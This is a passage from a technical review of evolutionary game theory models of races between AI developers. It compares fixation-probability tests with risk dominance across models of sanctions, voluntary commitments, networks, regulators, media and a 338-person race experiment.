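| Above 0.833 | Below 1/3 | Favoured | Opposed | AS |
| 0.778 to 0.833 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Opposed | Opposed | AS |
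| 0.733 to 0.778 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Opposed | Opposed | AU |
| 0.667 to 0.733 | 2/3 to 1 | Opposed | Favoured | AU |
| Below 0.667 | None | Opposed | Favoured | AU |

In the last row AU is the better reply to both strategies, so there is no barrier to its spread. The dilemma zone is therefore an ordinary prisoner's dilemma for most of its range, from 0.333 to 0.667, and a coordination game from 0.667 to 0.778, where playing safe is the better reply to other safe teams.

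The two tests give different results for the second row. These races are in the compliance zone, and in the long run a population will be safe more often than not. But a lone safe team among unsafe ones is less likely to be copied by everyone than a team whose strategy made no difference.

The thresholds of both tests rise and move closer together when more than two teams take part in a race. With m teams, a safe team wins a share of the prize, 1/m, only if all the others are safe too. An unsafe team shares only with other unsafe teams, so it gets the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on. Adding up these cases with equal weight gives H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m prizes, and Han and colleagues find that AS is risk-dominant if

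p_r > 1 − 1/(m H_m s).

For m = 2 the product m H_m is 3. The multiplayer version of the one-third law, which Gokhale and Traulsen review, gives the case with k unsafe teams a weight of k. This cancels the division of the prize among them, and the condition for selection to favour AS replacing AU becomes p_r > 1 − 1/(m²s). The thresholds for s = 1.5 are as follows, with the first and last columns again being new calculations:

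| Teams per race | AS replacing AU favoured above | AS risk-dominant above | AU replacing AS favoured below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.778 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 0.879 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.970 |

The collective threshold stays at 0.33 whatever the number of teams, so nearly the whole range above it becomes a dilemma. With ten teams, safe development prevails by either test only if a setback is almost certain.

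### A check against the published numbers

The July 2019 version includes two worked examples of an early race with s = 1.5, in a population of 100 with β = 0.01. For each pair of strategies, they give the fixation probability of the more likely takeover as a multiple of the neutral value. They also give the long-run shares.

The first example has p_r = 0.9, which is above all the thresholds for two teams. AS is 2.2 times as likely to replace AU as it would be under neutral drift, and CS is 1.9 times as likely. In the long run, the population spends half its time in AS, half in CS and practically none in AU. Both tests favour safety, as expected from the table.

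The second example has p_r = 0.75, which puts the barrier at 0.6, in the range where selection should oppose both takeovers while AU is risk-dominant. The published results match this prediction. Even takeovers by AU, the more likely ones, have only 0.14 and 0.13 times the neutral probability, yet AU's long-run frequency is 81 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AS and 9 per cent for CS.

These two facts are compatible because the shares depend only on the relative sizes of the fixation probabilities. An AU mutant among safe teams takes over about once in 700 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a neutral mutant. Judging by the long-run shares, a safe mutant among AU teams takes over only about once in 6,000. The population rarely leaves any of the three states, but it leaves AU least often and so spends most of its time there. Selection therefore favours AU in the sense of risk dominance,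 but not in the sense used in the 2004 paper.

Two examples in which five teams compete per race and the only strategies are AS and AU also fit. At p_r = 0.95, AS has a long-run share of 65 per cent, although its chance of taking over is 0.64 times that of a neutral mutant. At p_r = 0.93, AU has a long-run share of 68 per cent, with a chance of taking over 0.77 times the neutral value. Both values of p_r lie between 0.923 and 0.973, where neither strategy should be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

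### Why risk dominance suits this model better

The one-third law gets these cases right even though its main assumption, weak selection, does not hold. According to Wu and colleagues, selection under the Fermi rule is weak when Nβ is much smaller than 1, for payoffs of ordinary size. In the race examples, B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the payoffs are on the scale of B/W = 100. Multiplying this by N and β gives 100 when β = 0.01 and 1,000 when β = 0.1, which is the value of β in several of the 2020 results.

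How much this matters can be seen from the race with p_r = 0.9. The exact formula, with market income included, gives a single AS team among AU teams the following chances:

| β | Chance of taking over, relative to neutral |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |

The middle value is a little below the 2.2 in the published example. At β = 0.1, AS does worse than a neutral mutant, although the payoffs and the barrier are unchanged. Gokhale and Traulsen note that under strong selection the finite-population criterion for stability becomes the classical one. AU is then stable whenever d > b, which in the early race means whenever a setback is not certain, so a test against 1/N would give no useful threshold.

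Risk dominance, by contrast, does not depend on β under the Fermi rule. The zones therefore do not change with β, which Han and colleagues confirm numerically for all three values in the table. This is a good reason to use risk dominance for a model with such large payoffs.

The long run described by the stationary distribution can take extremely long to reach. At p_r = 0.8 and β = 0.1, which is inside the compliance zone, AS is risk-dominant by an enormous factor, but by the exact formula a single AS team among 99 AU teams takes over only about once in 13 trillion attempts. If all teams start out unsafe and safe ones appear one at a time, development will stay unsafe for any period that a regulator could care about. The zone boundaries still correctly describe the stationary distribution, but they are a much weaker guide to whether an unsafe industry will become safe without help.

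## 2020 to 2026: models of AI regulation and an experiment on the race

Some models that followed the race model let rival developers punish or reward each other, and others add regulators, journalists and users. Most still assume that strategies spread by the Fermi rule, and use fixation probabilities to calculate each strategy's long-run share. But with a third strategy or a second population, risk dominance between two strategies no longer determines which of them prevails.

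### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a strategy called PS to the early race. A PS team always develops safely. If its rival was unsafe in the last round, it slows the rival down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and loses some speed itself. Suppose both teams lose the same amount δ. For large W, the paper's condition for PS to be risk-dominant over AU simplifies to

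p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2δ).

Once δ reaches s, neither team makes any progress and nobody wins the prize. The threshold is then 1 − 1/s, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions this strong promote safety throughout the zone.

The one-third law asks for more. Applying it to the same payoffs, which is a new calculation, shows that selection favours a lone PS team replacing AU if p_r > 1 − 1/(4s − 2δ). For s = 1.5 the two thresholds are:

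| Speed lost by both teams | PS risk-dominant above | PS replacing AU favoured above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.333 | 0.667 |

This difference had no effect on the long-run shares in the two-strategy race, but it does here because the population also contains AS teams. PS and AS teams behave identically as long as nobody is unsafe, so a single AS team takes over a PS population with probability 1/N. In most of the dilemma zone, AU then easily replaces AS, and the population cycles from AU to PS to AS and back to AU. The ratio of time spent in PS to time spent in AU is close to N times the probability that a single PS team takes over an AU population. PS therefore has a larger share than AU only if that probability is above 1/N, which is the test from the 2004 paper.

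Under the exact formula, with the strongest sanction (s = 1.5), N = 100 and β = 0.01, PS is risk-dominant over AU by a factor of more than 10,000 at p_r = 0.6. But a lone PS team succeeds only about once in 12,000 attempts, and the population spends 99 per cent of the long run in AU. At p_r = 0.75, sanctions cut AU's share from 96 to about 31 per cent. So the claim about the whole zone holds for risk dominance but not for how often development is safe.

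Sanctions can also lead to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation, again counting only the developers' payoffs. If punishing slows a PS team by 0.3 units and its rival by a full unit, their speeds drop to 0.7 and 0.5, and the PS team wins the race. PS then beats AU even in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more on average if all were unsafe.

Rewards avoid the problem. A rewarding team, RS, gives up some of its own speed to make a safe rival faster. If g is the speed the rival gains minus the speed the giver loses, RS is risk-dominant over AU when p_r > 1 − (1 + g)/(3s). AS always does better than RS, since it accepts rewards and gives none, so RS stays rare and mainly helps the population move from AU to AS. When the risk is low, AU quickly displaces AS again and innovation continues. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development more than rewards do, except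 where rewards greatly slow the giver and greatly speed up the rival. The paper therefore recommends rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once a technology has proved dangerous.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator who punishes only in the dilemma zone must know which zone a race is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to avoid this requirement. The two teams can agree before a race to develop safely, and only a team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty.

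This gives five strategies. AS-out and AU-out never commit; AS-out always develops safely and AU-out always develops unsafely. AU-in commits and then cheats. AS-in and PS commit and honour the commitment, but PS also punishes cheats. If the rival refuses to commit, both AS-in and PS develop unsafely.

With s = 1.5 and β = 1, the most common strategy in the long run is AU-out in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. Without commitments, a sanction that reduces both teams' speed by one unit leaves unsafe development common in much of the dilemma zone, which is consistent with the cycle described above.

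The payoffs explain why commitments do better. Two PS teams each earn half a prize. When a PS team faces AU-out, both are unsafe and share the prize, so each earns v/2, where v is again (1 − p_r)s. This assumes that an unsafe PS team runs the same risk of a setback as AU-out, and it ignores market income and the cost of committing. AU-out also earns v/2 against itself. In the notation of the law, a = 1/2 and b = c = d = v/2. Since d − b is zero, PS faces no invasion barrier. The one-third law and risk dominance both reduce to v < 1, which is also the condition for safety to be better for the teams as a group.

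The scheme is weakest against AU-in players, who sign the agreement and then develop unsafely. Some of them survive when punishment is inefficient, and Han and colleagues stress that participants need an effective way to punish violations. An outside institution can punish violators instead of the rival, with similar results. The scheme also deliberately leaves low-risk races unregulated, which is a drawback if unsafe products harm people who never signed an agreement.

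### Races on a network

In all these models, any team can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), instead places AS and AU teams on networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. They judge outcomes by the average share of AU teams after long simulations with β = 1.

Teams start with random strategies, rather than as a lone mutant among 99 others. If half of a well-mixed population starts safe and selection is strong, AS should win when its invasion barrier is below one half. This would explain why the simulations of well-mixed populations reproduce the risk-dominance boundary.

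Square lattices, where every team has four or eight neighbours, changed almost nothing. Scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours and most teams have few, made safe development common over a much wider range of risks. Dividing each team's payoff by its number of neighbours nearly eliminated this effect, so it depends on the hubs' large total payoffs. A hub whose k neighbours all copy it wins k/2 prizes if it is safe and kv/2 if it is unsafe. Safety gives the higher payoff whenever v < 1, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

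Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected teams always develop safely. In the early race, a few of these teams moved much of the network towards safety. In the late race, a single one at the largest hub (0.1 per cent of the population) was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the industry has such hubs and whether smaller developers imitate them.

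### Users, regulators and the media

Later models add the people whom unsafe AI might harm. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game between a user, a developer and a regulator, each from a separate population of 100. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system, the developer whether to make it safe and the regulator whether to enforce the rules. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement penalizes unsafe developers by 1.5. The regulator receives funding of 4 when the user adopts the system.

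In the basic version, regulators never enforce anything, however severe the penalty, because they receive the same funding either way and enforcement costs them money. Paying them for each unsafe developer they catch helps for a while. But once developers become safe, there is nobody left to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns.

The more stable solution is for users to adopt only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding. When developers are safe and users are trusting, the regulator gains 4 minus the cost of enforcing. If enforcement costs 0.5, it gains 3.5, and the population settles on safe AI, enforcement and trust. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing, and the solution fails. Users who insist on a good record may then go without AI that would have benefited them despite being unsafe.

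Alalawi and colleagues use both the equations for infinite populations and long-run shares based on fixation probabilities, with β = 0.1. The one-third law plays no role in these transitions, because regulators don't play against other regulators. While the users and developers stay the same, the payoff gap D between enforcing and not enforcing is the same whether one regulator enforces or 99 do. There is no barrier inside the population, and the fixation probability becomes

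ρ = (1 − exp[−βD]) / (1 − exp[−NβD]).

This is above 1/N exactly when D is positive, which is also the condition for risk dominance. For the two enforcement costs above, ρ is 0.30 and about 0.000005.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, replaced the regulator with journalism that users can choose to follow. Users can always adopt, never adopt, pay for a good outlet that identifies unsafe developers with 90 per cent accuracy, or follow a free one that guesses. Of the good outlet's followers, 90 per cent adopt a safe developer's product and 10 per cent adopt an unsafe one's. Since each adoption earns the developer 0.4, safe development can be more profitable than unsafe development only if safety costs less than 0.32. In the calculations, cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or good journalism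 cost more than about 0.35.

Even below these limits, the outcome is uncertain. Once most developers are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then return until good journalism is worth paying for again. Of about 1.17 million starting points, 38.6 per cent led to a permanent state in which developers are unsafe and nobody adopts. The measure used here, the average rate of cooperation among users and developers, was 0.54 over all starting points. In simulations with mutation, finite populations did escape the unsafe state, so they are less likely to stay in it when new strategies keep appearing.

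In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let the same user and developer meet repeatedly, and define trust as checking the developer less often. A tit-for-tat user checks every round and stops adopting after a bad one, so an unsafe developer earns income only once. But checking costs money, so users who never check do best against safe developers. If this leads users to adopt without checking, only a penalty larger than the cost of safety keeps developers acting safely.

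Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that users adopt widely, and safe AI that users adopt widely. The last requires such a penalty and monitoring that costs little enough for users to check at least occasionally. The paper uses reinforcement learning as well as evolutionary dynamics. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from their own experience instead of copying others, so the spread of a mutant is not the right description of how their behavior changes.

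### An experiment with 338 participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the race online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, each paired with one rival. In every round, each player chose a safe step of length 1 or an unsafe step of length 1.5. An unsafe step also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe step. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

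Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe steps multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The payoffs allow a direct comparison with the theory. Over an average race, AS earns 59 against AS and 5.4 against AU. AU earns 121.6 and 68, both multiplied by one minus the maximum risk. The middle columns below are new calculations from these values, with the law applied as for a large population under weak selection. The last column gives the average share of unsafe choices from the second round on:

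| Maximum risk | Barrier for AS | Risk-dominant | Favoured to replace the other | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, AU always better | AU | AU | 64% |
| 60% | 0.68 | AU | AU | 56% |
| 90% | 0.03 | AS | AS | 56% |

Both tests predict a switch from unsafe to safe development between 60 and 90 per cent, but participants in the 60 and 90 per cent groups behaved almost identically. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, expecting more safe choices at 90 per cent. They had also registered a prediction that people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task would be more likely to develop unsafely, but found no significant effect.

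The 10 per cent group chose unsafe steps more often, but Fernández Domingos and Han added it later, after seeing that behaviour did not match their model. It also had a larger share of participants from South Africa, 67 of 97 compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group. The differences between the risk groups were not significant in regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics.

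The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. A rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the regression. In the regression planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs playing unsafely more often than others, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

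The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the raw averages, players made more unsafe choices when they were behind, but race position was significant on its own in only one of the four main regressions that included it (p = 0.048). That estimate applies only to rounds after both players had been safe. In rounds after a player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

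### What the fitted model means for fixation tests

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with AS, AU and two kinds of tit-for-tat, CS, which starts safe, and CAS, which starts unsafe. CAS defeats AS at little risk because its unsafe first step keeps it half a step ahead throughout the race. With strong selection, AU prevails when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, CAS when it is 60 per cent and CS when it is 90 per cent. CS does well at 90 per cent partly because it finishes just behind an unsafe rival, and losers face no setback.

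This version predicts much sharper differences than the experiment showed. The researchers therefore set the mutation rate at 0.05 to allow for noisy behaviour and found the best fit at β = 0.01. Selection this weak has little effect on a single decision. At 60 per cent risk, a lone AS player among AU players earns about 22 points less than they do, which raises its chance of copying one of them from 50 to 55 per cent. But the one-third law applies only when Nβ times the payoff gap is small, and in a population of 100 this product is about 22.

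The mutation rate is a more basic problem for the law, because tests based on fixation probabilities require mutations to be rare. A neutral mutant that takes over a population of 100 needs roughly 10,000 updates or more to do so, and at a mutation rate of 0.05, about 500 other mutations would occur in that time. The population is therefore hardly ever uniform, and comparing a fixation probability with 1/N or with another fixation probability does not describe its behavior. Describing that behavior requires calculating how often each mixture of strategies occurs, as the paper does. The σ condition of Tarnita and colleagues also allows frequent mutation, but only for two strategies under weak selection.

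These parameters do not measure how people learn. The fit compares the model with three medians, one for each risk level, and the researchers chose the mutation rate themselves. The experiment shows how people respond to a rival within a race, but β describes how strategies spread between races. Each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs were doing, so nobody could copy a more successful player from a wider population.

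Generalizing from these pairs to laboratories or states is a much larger step. A company or government decides through many people, faces several rivals and can negotiate, inspect or regulate. It may also care about harm to others, which the experiment left out because each setback harmed only the participant who had it. The study suggests that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but the experiment did not vary that pressure. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group to show whether competition itself made people act less safely.
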